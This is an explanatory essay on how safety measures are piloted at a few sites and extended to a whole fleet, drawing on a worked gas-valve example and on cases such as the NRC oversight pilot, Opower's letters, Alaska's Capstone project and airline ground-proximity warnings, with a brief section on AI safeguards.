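# Extending a safety measure from pilot sites to a whole fleet of deployments

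## What a safety pilot is and how it leads to fleet-wide use

A safety pilot is a trial of a new safety measure at a few sites. A regulator or company studies the results before deciding whether to use the measure everywhere. US agencies have piloted a new brake light on taxis and a new inspection system at nuclear plants, and the English health service has piloted an emergency helpline for hospital patients. The first sites bear the cost and risk of trying the measure, and the others learn from them. How much the others can learn depends on the question the pilot was designed to answer and on how closely the first sites resemble them.

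In an invented example, ten companies run 50 plants that handle the same toxic gas. Thirty of the plants have an older layout and 20 have a newer one. An engineer proposes a valve that shuts the gas line automatically when a sensor detects a leak. The valve is a *safety measure*, which is any device, procedure, software or rule added to reduce the chance or size of harm. Each plant is a *site*, one unit that can have the measure or lack it. The 50 plants make up the *fleet*, which is all the sites that should eventually have the measure. The ten companies are the *operators*, which run the sites and are accountable for their safety. If five plants fit the valve early so that engineers can study it there, those five are *pilot sites*, and fitting it at the other 45 is the *extension*.

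### Three exercises under one name

People use the word "pilot" for at least three exercises. An *effect test* shows whether the measure reduces harm. At the 50 plants, it would compare leaks at plants with and without the valve. An *installation trial* shows how to fit the measure and get people to use it properly. At the plants, it would show how long a plant must shut down for the fitting, and whether night crews switch the sensor off because it is noisy. In a *review rehearsal*, the regulator tries out its own forms, inspections and pass marks. This would show whether inspectors can tell a good installation from a bad one.

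The high-mounted brake light, the third red lamp in the middle of a car's rear, was tested on Washington taxis in the late 1970s. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) reports that taxis with the lamp had 36 percent fewer rear impacts per million miles than a control group of the same makes and models with ordinary lights. A second test, with the lamp on 2,500 telephone company cars, found a 35 percent reduction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, then required the lamp on new cars from September 1985. In police crash records from eight states, Kahane and Hertz found a reduction of 8.5 percent in 1987 and only 4.3 percent from 1989 to 1995. The lamp's benefits still exceeded its cost several times over, but the tests had overstated its long-term effect about eightfold. Different ways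 of recording crashes may explain part of the gap. Drivers may also have grown used to the lamp as it became common, which a test on some 3,000 cars could not have detected.

Martha's Rule is closer to an installation trial. It gives patients, families and staff in English hospitals a way to call for an urgent review by another team when a patient is getting worse. The health service named 143 pilot sites in May 2024, and NHS England's *NHS announces 143 hospitals to roll out ‘Martha’s Rule’ in next step* (2024) promised that an evaluation would inform any wider use. The health service extended the rule to the remaining 67 acute hospital sites in September 2025, before that evaluation was finished. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025) justified the extension with 4,906 calls and 241 potentially life-saving interventions. The interim evaluation, summarized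 in NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026), looked in depth at three hospitals and dealt mainly with how people experienced the scheme and who had trouble reaching it. *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, the plan for a three-year outcome study by NIHR, the health service's research funder, still treats it as an open question whether the rule reduces deterioration across all patient groups. The call counts show that people use the helpline and that doctors act on many of the calls, but not how many of those patients would have reached intensive care anyway.

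The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rehearsed a new oversight process in 1999. The process combined performance figures from the plants with inspection findings to determine how closely the agency would watch each plant. The pilot ran for six months at 13 plants, according to the NRC's *Pilot Program* page. Travers (2000), in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program*, listed its objectives: to see whether the parts of the process worked efficiently, to find and fix faulty procedures and, only "to the extent possible", to evaluate effectiveness. In six months, inspectors could not fully try out the procedures for responding to events or for the annual assessment. Some regional staff doubted that the process would reveal a declining plant before its safety margins had shrunk significantly. Travers attributed their doubt partly to a lack of experience with problem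 plants. The NRC's later fire-protection pilot was also largely a rehearsal, since the goals that Lain (2005) listed in *NFPA 805 Transition Pilot Program* included document templates and better inspection procedures.

Confusing these exercises does harm because "we piloted it" sounds like a claim that the measure works. If the valve goes smoothly into five plants, the operators know that it fits, but not yet whether it stops leaks. They may also abandon a good measure because a small installation trial found no fall in accidents, even though five plants were too few to show one. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, found "considerable confusion" over the term among ministers and civil servants. Some "pilots" tested policies that nobody could still change. Jowell wanted every pilot's purpose declared in advance.

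A declaration may not be enough, because the people involved want different things. Ettelt and Mays (2015), in *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots*, observe that local managers tend to see a pilot as a chance to promote change, while researchers may see it as a call for a rigorous experiment. Medicine has the same problem despite having a formal definition. Under the *CONSORT 2010 statement* on pilot trials, a reporting standard, the main aim of a pilot trial is to find out whether a later, full trial is feasible. Yet *Pilot trials in physical activity journals* found that 55 percent of the sampled articles reporting randomised pilot trials listed no feasibility objective. One study can answer two questions if its designers plan for both and measure each separately. *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* describes medical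 designs that test both a treatment and the way of introducing it.

### Two opposite errors

A pilot exists to avoid spreading a faulty measure everywhere. A fault can be easy to miss when a measure works on average but is dangerous to one group, as air bags were. NHTSA estimated that by November 1996 air bags had saved 1,664 people in the United States, 164 of them passengers. The agency also knew of 31 crashes in which a passenger-side air bag had killed a child. Manufacturers later redesigned air bags, and *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* found 83 percent fewer deaths caused by air bags in low-speed crashes.

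The opposite error is to leave most sites unprotected while studying a few. The brake-light tests ended in 1979, but the lamp did not become compulsory on new cars until 1985, or on new light trucks until 1993. Kahane and Hertz estimate that the lamp prevents at least 92,000 police-reported crashes a year once every car and light truck has one, and each year of delay postponed that benefit by a year. Some delay is deliberate. Jowell describes the "long grass" pilot, which a government starts in the hope that a controversial decision will go away.

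Whether to run a pilot first depends partly on how likely the valve is to have a hidden fault. Suppose each of the 50 plants has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious leak each year, and a sound valve prevents half of such leaks. During a one-year pilot at five plants, the other 45 go without the valve and have, on average, 45 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.225, serious leaks that it would have prevented. If the valve instead has a fault and, on balance, adds two serious leaks per hundred plant-years, fitting it to those 45 plants for the same year would add an average of 45 × 0.02, or 0.9, leaks. If *p* is the chance that the valve has the fault, waiting is better when *p* × 0.9 is greater than (1 − *p*) × 0.225, or when *p* is above 0.2.

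That calculation overstates the pilot's benefit because it assumes that a year at five plants would expose the fault. Only 0.1 extra leaks would be expected across those plants, so a team that counted only leaks would probably see none and approve the valve. The team would do better to track a more frequent event, such as the valve closing when no gas had escaped. *Interim protection*, a temporary measure at the sites still waiting, reduces the risk of delaying the rollout for a pilot. Extra patrols with hand-held gas detectors would serve this purpose at the 45 waiting plants.

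### From the first sites to the whole fleet

A safety pilot starts with the choice of sites. The NRC picked its 13 plants as a cross section, with different designs and levels of performance. The Martha's Rule pilot grew from a target of at least 100 sites to 143 because so many clinicians were interested. That makes it harder to infer how other sites would respond, since keen sites may get more out of a measure than reluctant ones. *Site selection bias* is the error that arises when the sites that go first respond to the measure differently from the rest.

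The right number of sites and length of study depend on the question. A few months may be enough to find a badly worded form, but studying a rare accident may take hundreds of plant-years. The NRC's six months proved too short even for a rehearsal. Travers reported that the agency would need at least a year at all plants to say how much inspection effort the new process took.

Then someone has to review the results, preferably against criteria set beforehand and with outsiders taking part. The NRC's panel included the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. Because of the pilot, the agency made small changes to the process, dropping one performance indicator and giving plants 21 days instead of 14 to report their figures. A review can also end with a decision not to expand the measure, and Jowell considers a pilot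 successful if it exposes a bad policy.

A *generic review* covers features that all sites of a type share, such as the valve's closing mechanism. It is done once, and its findings carry over to the other sites. Features that may differ between plants, such as the pipework around the valve, need a *site-specific check* at each one. If all five pilot plants have the newer layout, the pilot does not show whether the valve will work with the pipework at the thirty plants that have the older one.

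The extension can happen in *waves*, groups of sites that receive the measure in the same period. Between waves, the regulator or operator can set a *hold point*, a stage at which extension stops until stated conditions are met. Deadlines may set the pace, as they did for collision-avoidance equipment on airliners. Not every extension uses waves; the NRC extended its measure to all commercial plants at once in April 2000.

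After that, the task is to watch for problems and correct them. The NRC's commissioners told staff in *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000) that full-scale use would "inevitably reveal issues" that the pilot had not exposed, and they ordered a second evaluation panel and a report on the first year. Correction may mean a redesign, as with air bags, or a *rollback*, which is removing the measure or returning to its earlier version. An operator has to plan for rollback before the extension, because it can't return to old equipment that it has scrapped.

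### Who decides

Who has the power to decide depends on whether the measure is voluntary or a regulator requires it. For the valve, decisions would typically be divided like this.

| Step | Voluntary valve | Compulsory valve |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Operators offer their own plants | The regulator selects plants, often from volunteers |
| Size | Operators set the number and length, within their budgets | The regulator sets both |
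| Review | Operators judge the results; the regulator steps in if the valve changes something it has approved | The regulator judges the results |
| Sort | Each operator decides what applies to its plants | The regulator settles the common part; each operator shows that its plant fits |
| Extend | Each operator decides whether and when | The regulator sets deadlines |
| Watch and correct | Each operator may alter or remove the valve | Operators report faults; the regulator approves changes or removal |

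Real cases often mix the columns. The law required the third brake light only on new cars, but owners of older cars could add one by choice, and Kahane and Hertz report that suppliers had made or imported about four million kits for this by mid-1986. A measure can also change columns, as Martha's Rule did when it became part of the NHS Standard Contract, according to *The implementation of Martha's Rule*, a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson. A measure that stays voluntary may never reach the whole fleet. In the fire-protection case, the NRC records that two companies volunteered the pilot plants. After its first approval in 2010, the NRC approved 26 more programs, and it expects no further applicants.

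### Two senses of a fleet in AI

In AI, "fleet" can mean two things, and the table applies differently to each. The first is a single developer's range of models and products. Each product, such as a chat application or a coding agent, is a site, and the developer is the only operator. The developer can try a *safeguard* (a safety measure attached to a model or product, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests) on one product and then extend it to the others. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer makes every decision in the table itself. But the sites keep changing, and each *release* (a new version of a model or product put into use) may replace the version under study before the review is over.

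The other fleet is the set of all AI developers. Each developer is both a site and an operator, and extension means that other companies adopt what one company tried, which requires their consent or a regulator's order. Success across the first fleet is weak evidence about the second, because a filter that works on ten of one developer's products has worked at only one company, with one set of engineers and one way of building models.

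A US attempt to regulate medical software had to deal with both kinds of fleet. From 2017 to 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a system in which it would assess a software company's general quality practices and then review each of its products more lightly. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the agency judged the approach impractical under existing law. Only nine companies took part, because a federal paperwork law requires separate approval before an agency asks ten or more respondents the same questions. Few devices came up for review. The FDA could not demand more information than the law already required, so it relied on what the companies volunteered, and it struggled to develop one repeatable method from nine different sets of records.

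## Choosing the first sites

The choice of which five plants get the valve first limits what the planners can learn from the pilot. They have to decide who chooses the plants, how difficult those first sites should be, and how much the sites should differ from one another.

### Volunteers, easy sites and dangerous ones

Volunteers are the easiest to work with. They install the measure promptly, tolerate interruptions and share records that the law doesn't require them to. A regulator that can't compel anyone may have no alternative to using them. The NRC's fire-protection pilot relied on companies that offered their Harris and Oconee plants. The drawback is site selection bias, since an eager operator may have advantages that other sites lack, such as spare engineers or a manager who checks that the night crew has left the sensor on. An AI developer choosing the first product for a filter,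 or a regulator choosing the first AI company, may be just as tempted to start with whoever is most eager.

If the regulator picks the sites, it can include operators who would rather not take part. Some of them will fit the valve badly and then blame the valve. Including them spoils an effect test, which needs the valve properly in place, but helps an installation trial, because the extension will also reach many unwilling operators.

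An easy site, such as a new plant with ample room around the gas line, suits the first fitting, when the engineers mainly want to know whether the valve closes at all. A typical site gives the best single estimate of how the valve will work at the average plant, but it lacks the unusual features that tend to expose faults. Success at a hard site, such as an old plant with cramped pipework, gives some reason to expect success at easier plants. Failure there is harder to interpret, because it shows that the valve has a limit but not how many plants are too difficult for it, and the engineers may drop a measure that would have worked in most of the fleet.

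Starting with the most dangerous sites, which are not always the hardest to fit, protects the people at greatest risk and produces evidence sooner, since there are more accidents to count. But a plant that has just had a run of leaks will probably have fewer next year even without a valve, because the run was partly bad luck. A team that picks the plants with the worst recent records and compares leaks before and after fitting the valve will credit the valve with some of that improvement. A control group of equally bad plants without the valve guards against this mistake.

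Piloting the valve at a single plant is cheap and limits the harm from a faulty valve to that plant, but the result reflects both the valve and whatever is peculiar to the plant. Using several different plants lets the engineers see whether the valve's effect varies, though they study each plant less closely.

### The first ten sites of an energy program

The clearest measurement of site selection bias comes from outside the safety field. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines a program that the company Opower ran for American electric utilities. Opower mailed households a two-page letter that compared their electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and suggested ways to save. In each trial, some households received the letters and a randomly chosen control group did not, so each result was valid for the households in that trial. By February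 2013, the program had run in 111 trials at 58 utilities, with 8.6 million households. Each trial counts as a site, and some utilities ran several on different groups of customers.

Allcott asked what an analyst who had seen only the first ten sites would have predicted for the next 101. Those ten made up a larger pilot than most, covering 508,000 households around the country, and the letters cut electricity use by an average of 1.7 percent. He then adjusted for known differences between the early and later households in two standard ways. One method assumes that the effect rises or falls in a straight line with traits such as house size. The other gives more weight to the early households that most resemble the later ones.

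At the 101 later sites, the letters cut electricity use by 1.26 percent. The straight-line forecast was too high by 0.66 percentage points, about half the true effect, and the reweighted forecast was too high by 0.41 points, about a third of it. In a national program, errors of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The linear adjustment made the forecast worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and they made up 36 percent of households at the later sites, compared with 12 percent at the first ten. The adjustment therefore raised the forecast by about 0.24 points, although actual savings were lower. Something the household data did not capture was holding down savings at the later sites.

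Allcott traced part of the decline to the order in which each utility enrolled its customers. Many utilities began with the households that used the most electricity and so had the most to cut, then, if the letters worked, extended them to other customers. Each later site at the same utility saved, on average, 0.09 points less than the one before, and much of that trend arose because utilities moved from heavy users to lighter ones.

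Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until results elsewhere looked good and states had tightened their conservation targets. Their customers saved less energy, perhaps because they paid less attention to the company's mail. Large utilities, by contrast, were more likely to take part even though their customers appear to have saved somewhat less, possibly because city dwellers are less likely to know the neighbors the letter compares them with.

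Hardly any of the selection between utilities was deliberate. Opower's founders started with people they knew, then cold-called other utilities, approaching 50 to 100 to sign up the first ten. Neither they nor the utilities had much idea where the letters would work best. A regulator who phones plants to find willing ones would recruit in much the same way.

The features of the utilities that Allcott could measure explain just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites, which suggests that correcting for the bias afterwards would be hard. Allcott also tried such a correction as results accumulated, but it was unreliable until about 25 sites had joined, and few safety pilots have that many.

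Allcott compared forecasts from the sites that volunteered first with forecasts from sites drawn at random out of the 111. Adding sites in the order they volunteered gave worse forecasts until only the last 10 to 30 sites remained to be added. He also tried drawing half the sites from places that scored high on income and environmentalism and half from places that scored low. With fewer than 14 sites, this reduced the error by only about 6.5 percent compared with a plain random draw, so most of the benefit came from random selection.

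A forecast from one site to another is right only if the measure has the same effect at both, which is rarely plausible. A forecast from many sites to many others requires only that the differences in effect average out, which they tend to do when the pilot sites are chosen at random. If sites volunteer instead, the differences can all be in the same direction.

### From electricity bills to accidents

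The Opower letters are a good test of site selection. Every utility sent much the same letter, so the differences in savings came mainly from the places and the people. A safety measure can vary more, because each operator installs it, maintains it and trains staff to use it, so a capable volunteer has more ways to get a better result than the rest of the fleet will.

Surgery offers a closer parallel. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear a hardened artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with low death rates and experience with the operation could take part. The trials found the operation fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. Researchers then examined a broader set of records and found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at some hospitals. It was sensible to keep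 unpracticed surgeons out of the trials, but doctors then applied the result to hospitals that would not have qualified.

The size of the Opower error doesn't carry over to a gas valve, and even its direction might not. Allcott points out that organizations that like to try new programs may already have several similar ones, so another adds little. A chemical company that volunteers for a pilot may already have good detectors and frequent patrols, so the valve would prevent fewer leaks there than at a neglected plant. A pilot at volunteer sites would then underestimate the valve's benefit to the rest of the fleet.

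Electricity use is also far easier to measure than safety. Every household has a meter, so Allcott could detect differences of a fraction of a percent. Serious accidents are so rare that a safety pilot could have the same bias without anyone noticing. A letter about electricity does little harm where it fails, but a valve could make some plants more dangerous. A safety team therefore needs to look for sites where the measure might backfire, as well as estimate its average effect.

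### A cross section that left out the worst plants

When the NRC announced the plants it had chosen for its 1999 oversight pilot, it said it wanted a broad range of performance, both of the main American reactor types, and a variety of steam-supply systems and ages. Where possible, it took two plants with different levels of performance from each of its four regions. For practical reasons, it also considered how well its staff knew each plant, whether key inspectors were about to leave, and whether the operator was busy renewing a license or replacing steam generators. It left out plants in long shutdowns caused by poor performance.

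Before the pilot, the staff tried the process on paper with performance data from four locations. Travers (1999), in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements (Follow-up to SECY-99-007)*, proposed starting full use only if the pilot met success criteria set in advance. The pilot ran from May 30 to November 27, 1999, at 13 plants in nine locations.

The NRC counted 19 criteria, but the report of its evaluation panel, chaired by an NRC manager, lists 20. Many had a numerical pass mark. For example, each performance indicator had to be accurate for at least eight of the nine locations, and a review had to confirm at least 95 percent of the safety ratings that inspectors gave their findings. The panel considered ten criteria met and four not met (Travers, 1999, *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel*). It had too little data to decide on another four, and it didn't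 specifically evaluate the last two. It found, among other failures, that plants had reported inaccurate figures, inspectors' hours on the same procedure varied too widely, and results had reached the public late.

The panel still recommended going ahead. A missed criterion marked a problem to fix but did not automatically block the expansion. Reporting errors had also declined during the six months, and few would have changed how the NRC responded to a plant.

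The more serious gap came partly from the choice of plants. The new process used a table, the action matrix, to set the NRC's response to each plant, with stronger responses in each successive column. Travers told the commissioners that the pilot used only the first two columns. The process was meant to catch plants in decline, but no pilot plant was doing badly enough to call for the stronger responses. The staff tried to fill the gap with a tabletop exercise based on serious events at plants outside the pilot. Such an exercise can test whether the written rules lead to a sensible response, but not whether inspectors would have spotted the trouble.

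The NRC had some excuse for leaving out the shut-down plants, because its procedures for overseeing them were still unfinished when the pilot ended. Even a perfectly representative sample might not have done better. Badly performing plants are rare, so a regulator testing a system for catching them has to include some deliberately. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of the 95 reactors under the process were in the top category for 2025 and five were in the second. A random draw of 13 from those 95 would miss all five reactors 47 percent of the time, and no draw could test the responses to plants in lower categories.

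Full use began in April 2000, three months later than first planned. Besides changing the indicators, the staff extended the time allowed for assessment letters from four weeks to eight, revised most of the inspection documents, and wrote a procedure for the rare cases in which the NRC should depart from the action matrix. Inspectors could now record signs of wider weakness, such as repeated human error, that the rating method could not easily score. In NRC's *Revised Reactor Oversight Process*, the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards called that method incomplete and described the thresholds for the performance indicators as controversial.

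In March 2000, Vietti-Cook told the staff that the commissioners had approved the first extension for every operating commercial plant except D.C. Cook in Michigan, whose reactors had been shut down since 1997. The pilot had also excluded plants in long shutdowns.

### Starting where accidents were frequent

Small aircraft in Alaska often fly through mountains and bad weather with little help from the ground, and the state's accident rate was far higher than the rest of the country's. From 1999 to 2006, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and the industry ran a safety project there called Capstone. It began in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, in the southwest, and later moved to the southeast.

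Capstone's central technology was Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an aircraft works out its position from satellites and broadcasts it by radio. With a receiver, known as ADS-B In, the pilot can also see nearby aircraft on a cockpit display and receive weather information. The FAA provided both the cockpit equipment and the ground stations, according to its *Capstone Project, 1999 to 2006*. This removed one source of selection bias, because operators who couldn't afford the equipment could still take part.

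A commonly quoted result from the Capstone project is an accident rate roughly 40 percent lower for equipped aircraft. According to *Better With ADS-B The Proof is In*, a later study by Howell and King found that Alaskan air taxis with ADS-B In had a 55 percent lower accident rate than those without it. That would amount to about 90 accidents avoided between 2005 and 2017. The FAA had expected a reduction of only 20 percent. Howell and King used arrival and departure records to estimate how often aircraft flew, and identified the equipped ones from Capstone's records or, in later years, from the aircraft's own broadcasts.

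How much of this the equipment caused is less certain. The overall accident rate includes accidents that a cockpit display might prevent, such as mid-air collisions, and others that it can't, such as engine failures. If the display were responsible, the first kind should fall much more than the second, but a regional fleet has so few accidents of any one kind that the two are hard to compare. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Study shows accidents less likely with ADS-B In* quotes an analysis that found lower accident rates for equipped aircraft in both Alaska and the 48 contiguous states. According to the analysis, this "does not prove that ADS-B In applications could have prevented the accidents" of unequipped flights.

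Other explanations are possible. AVweb's *…And Moving Capstone To The Lower 48* gives part of the credit to other programs, including better pilot training. Those programs could explain a fall in Alaska's accidents over time, but they could explain a gap between equipped and unequipped aircraft only if operators with the equipment also got more of the training. Operators who accept new equipment, even free equipment, may also be more careful in other ways.

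Alaska was a good place to begin if the aim was to prevent accidents soon, but its results were a poor basis for forecasting the benefit elsewhere. A pilot who flies without radar coverage or good weather reports gains more from a display than one who already has both. Even if the equipment cut accidents by the same percentage everywhere, it would prevent fewer per flight in regions with lower accident rates.

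An FAA spokesman told AVweb that the agency now had to look seriously at using the technology in the contiguous states. The FAA folded Capstone into its national ADS-B program in January 2007. The national rule, in force since 2020, requires aircraft in the busier parts of controlled airspace to broadcast their positions, but it doesn't require them to carry a receiver, which is the equipment that the accident studies examined. The rule also doesn't apply in uncontrolled airspace, where many Alaskan operators fly, so it leaves out much of the flying that Capstone was set up to protect.

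### Picking five of the 50 plants

For the valve, the planners can combine a random draw with a deliberate search for plants where it might work poorly. They first ask the engineers which features of a plant are most likely to change how well the valve works. Suppose the engineers name layout and sensor maintenance. The older layout has more pipe beyond the valve, so more gas escapes after it closes. Some plants have their own technicians to keep the sensors accurate, while others rely on a contractor who visits once a month. The planners can leave region and company size off the list unless someone can explain why they would affect the valve.

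Two features with two values each divide the fleet into four groups, or *strata*. A third feature would make eight groups, too many for a pilot with five sites. The last column of the table gives the true share of serious leaks that the valve would prevent in each group, which the planners don't know when they choose the sites.

| Layout | Sensor maintenance | Plants | Leaks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
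| Newer | Own technicians | 14 | 80% |
| Newer | Visiting contractor | 6 | 60% |
| Older | Own technicians | 12 | 40% |
| Older | Visiting contractor | 18 | 30% |

If every plant is equally likely to have a leak, the valve prevents half of all serious leaks across the fleet: (14 × 80 + 6 × 60 + 12 × 40 + 18 × 30) ÷ 50 = 50 percent.

Suppose the regulator asks for volunteers. The first five offers come from companies with modern plants and technicians to spare, so all five sites belong to the first group. In the pilot, the valve prevents 80 percent of leaks. With a 1 in 100 chance of a serious leak at each plant each year, the fleet would have ten serious leaks in 20 years without the valve. The regulator expects the valve to reduce that to two, but the fleet has five. The error came from the choice of sites, not from how anyone ran the pilot, so more volunteers of the same kind would only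 have made the regulator more confident in the wrong estimate.

With strata, the planners pick one plant at random from each group, for four sites in total. They weight each result by the number of plants in its group, which gives 50 percent. A simple average would give 52.5 percent because it puts too little weight on the large, difficult last group. Real results would be much less tidy. Five plants have too few serious leaks to give a useful count, so the engineers would have to release a harmless test gas and see how often the valve closes in time. The planners also can't tell from one plant per group how much the plants within that group differ.

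For the fifth site, the planners deliberately choose the plant where they think the valve is most likely to fail, an older one with a long run of pipe and worn joints. When the valve closes suddenly there, it sends a pressure surge back up the pipe, which loosens a joint and causes a leak. None of the five volunteer plants had pipework that could have revealed this problem. The engineers can now make the valve close more slowly before anyone fits it at the other 45 plants. The planners leave the fifth plant out of the average because they chose it for being extreme, and they check how many other plants have similar joints.

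A lottery works only if the plants it picks take part. When American officials planned a large evaluation of job training in the 1980s, they hoped to draw sites at random from 20 strata. Allcott recounts that they approached 200 sites and 16 agreed. If an operator refuses to join the valve pilot, the planners can draw another plant from the same group and record the reason for the refusal. They can also try harder to persuade reluctant operators, for instance by paying for the fitting, as the FAA did in Alaska. If nearly every plant in a group still refuses, the result for that group depends on volunteers, and the planners should be as suspicious of it as they would be of any other result from volunteers.

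## Deciding how large and how long the pilot should be

With five plants chosen, the planners have to decide how long to study them before fitting the valve at the other 45. A longer pilot has a better chance of exposing a fault, but it leaves the waiting plants unprotected for longer. Because serious leaks are rare, having none at five plants may be only weak evidence that the valve works.

### When a pilot is worth the wait

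The earlier comparison between waiting and fitting the valve immediately assumed that a one-year pilot at five plants would expose any fault. A more careful comparison allows for pilots that miss the fault and pilots of different lengths. Let *q* be the chance that the valve has a hidden fault, *d* the chance that the pilot finds it, and *c* the cost of the fault at each plant with the valve. Let *h* be the yearly cost of leaks at an unprotected plant, *e* the share of that cost that the valve prevents, and *T* the length of the pilot in years.

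Take one of the 45 waiting plants. If its operator fits the valve at once, the expected loss from the fault is *q* × *c*. If the operator waits, the engineers may find the fault and fix it first, which reduces the expected loss by *q* × *d* × *c*. But the plant then spends *T* years without the valve and suffers *h* × *e* × *T* of harm that the valve would have prevented. Waiting is better when

*q* × *d* × *c* > *h* × *e* × *T*

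The five pilot plants drop out of the comparison because they get the valve at once either way.

Suppose *q* is 0.2, *d* is 0.7, *c* is $3 million, *h* is $1 million and *e* is 0.5. The pilot then saves each waiting plant an expected 0.2 × 0.7 × $3 million, or $420,000. Waiting costs each plant $500,000 a year. A six-month pilot therefore has a net benefit of $170,000 per plant, and a one-year pilot has a net loss of $80,000. The pilot breaks even at about ten months.

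The weakest assumption is that *d* stays at 0.7 however long the pilot lasts, which would make the shortest pilot the best. *d* rises with time, quickly at first and then more slowly as the easy faults run out. Suppose the pilot has the same chance each month of exposing a still-hidden fault, and *d* reaches 0.7 after six months. After a year *d* would be 0.91, and the year-long pilot would beat immediate installation by $46,000 a plant, though the six-month pilot would still be better. Another month of waiting costs about $42,000 a plant, so it pays only if it raises *d* by at least seven percentage points. On these figures, the planners should stop after about five months.

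The formula also assumes that a faulty valve still prevents its usual share of leaks. If a faulty valve prevents nothing, as in the earlier comparison, a delay costs something only when the valve is sound, so the cost of a year's wait falls to $400,000 and the one-year pilot becomes slightly better. Interim protection also lowers the cost of waiting. If patrols with hand-held detectors prevent $200,000 of harm a year at each waiting plant, the wait costs $300,000 a year, and a one-year pilot pays as long as the patrols cost less than $120,000 a plant.

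Finally, the formula assumes that without a pilot, all 45 valves would be fitted at once. If there are only enough fitters for 15 plants a year, most plants would have to wait anyway, and a pilot during that time adds little to their wait.

The inputs are too rough to put much weight on a margin of $80,000. Raising *q* from 0.2 to 0.24 would reverse the conclusion about the one-year pilot. The formula is more useful for showing which guess the decision depends on, so that the planners can work on improving that guess.

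### A warning system for every airliner within a year

In the early 1970s, crews repeatedly flew sound aircraft into the ground without realizing they were about to hit it. A ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm when, for example, an aircraft is descending too fast for its height above the terrain. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, recommended such a system for all airline aircraft in December 1971 (NTSB, 1971). The FAA proposed a rule in September 1974. On December 1 of that year, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no such system, according to AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age*.

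The FAA issued its final rule, *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, 17 days later. It gave airlines until December 1, 1975 to install a warning system in every large jet and turboprop. The agency had not yet finished the technical standard for the equipment, and the rule did not provide for a trial at a few airlines first.

Some manufacturers were late, and the airlines' trade association expected only 78.5 percent of its members' aircraft to be ready by the deadline. In October 1975, the first amendment to the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* let individual airlines apply for extensions of up to six months.

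The other problem was false alarms. Several airlines had switched the system on early to get their crews used to it, and at least two major ones were getting far too many warnings. Alarms went off in normal climbs after takeoff, in high-altitude cruise, and on correctly flown approaches over flat land. The trade association feared that the industry would end up with "a black box that nobody trusts". A week before the deadline, the FAA issued a second amendment to its *Ground Proximity Warning Systems*, in which it expected hundreds of such warnings a week once the rule took effect. It let aircraft take off with the system out of action until September 1976 while airlines collected data on its reliability, which in effect meant running the pilot after ordering the extension.

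By August 1976 the FAA had traced much of the trouble with false warnings to standards that applied the same warning thresholds to all aircraft. Many aircraft can land with more than one flap setting, for instance, but the system recognized only one and sounded an alarm at the others. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning-Glide Slope Deviation Alerting System* introduced a revised standard, stated that false warnings were "no longer a problem" and allowed no further delay.

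Crashes of this kind then became rare. In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, Porter and Loomis (1981) counted 17 from 1971 to 1975 and two from 1976 to 1980, among airliners in the United States and US carriers abroad. In one of the two later crashes, the crew ignored the system's alarm. Porter and Loomis put the probability of a decline this large by chance at less than seven in a million. They seem to have assumed that the expected number for any five years was exactly 17. Allowing for chance in both periods, and assuming the same amount of flying in each, the probability is about 1 in 2,700, which is still very small.

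Even when a result is unlikely to be chance, something other than the safety measure may have caused it. FAA World (1976), the agency's magazine, reported that the FAA was also adding a low-altitude alarm to air traffic controllers' radar. In the incident reports that Porter and Loomis examined, the cockpit system had probably prevented three disasters and the radar alarm another three. The FAA had also acted after a run of crashes, so some improvement was likely anyway, as with plants picked for their bad records.

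Even so, the case against a year-long pilot is strong. The fall amounts to about three fewer crashes a year. If the cockpit system accounts for half of that, delaying it across the fleet for a year would have meant one or two more crashes, each of which could have killed as many people as Flight 514. The fault was annoying and left some aircraft without protection for months, but engineers could fix it, and *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) found no evidence that false alarms had caused an accident. Pilots' distrust of the system may have done more harm. *Implementing TCAS*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes later crashes to pilots who ignored the warning or turned it off.

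A short pilot might have been better than either course. The false alarms were frequent enough that two airlines came across them in ordinary service before the deadline, so *d* would have been high after a few months. Three years passed between the safety board's recommendation and the rule, so a trial in 1972 or 1973 could have exposed the problem without delaying the rule.

### What a clean record proves

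False alarms were common enough to show up on just a few aircraft. A rare failure may never occur during a pilot, and the planners then have to decide how much a count of zero should reassure them.

If each trial has a probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate when *n* trials produce no failures. This is called the *rule of three*.

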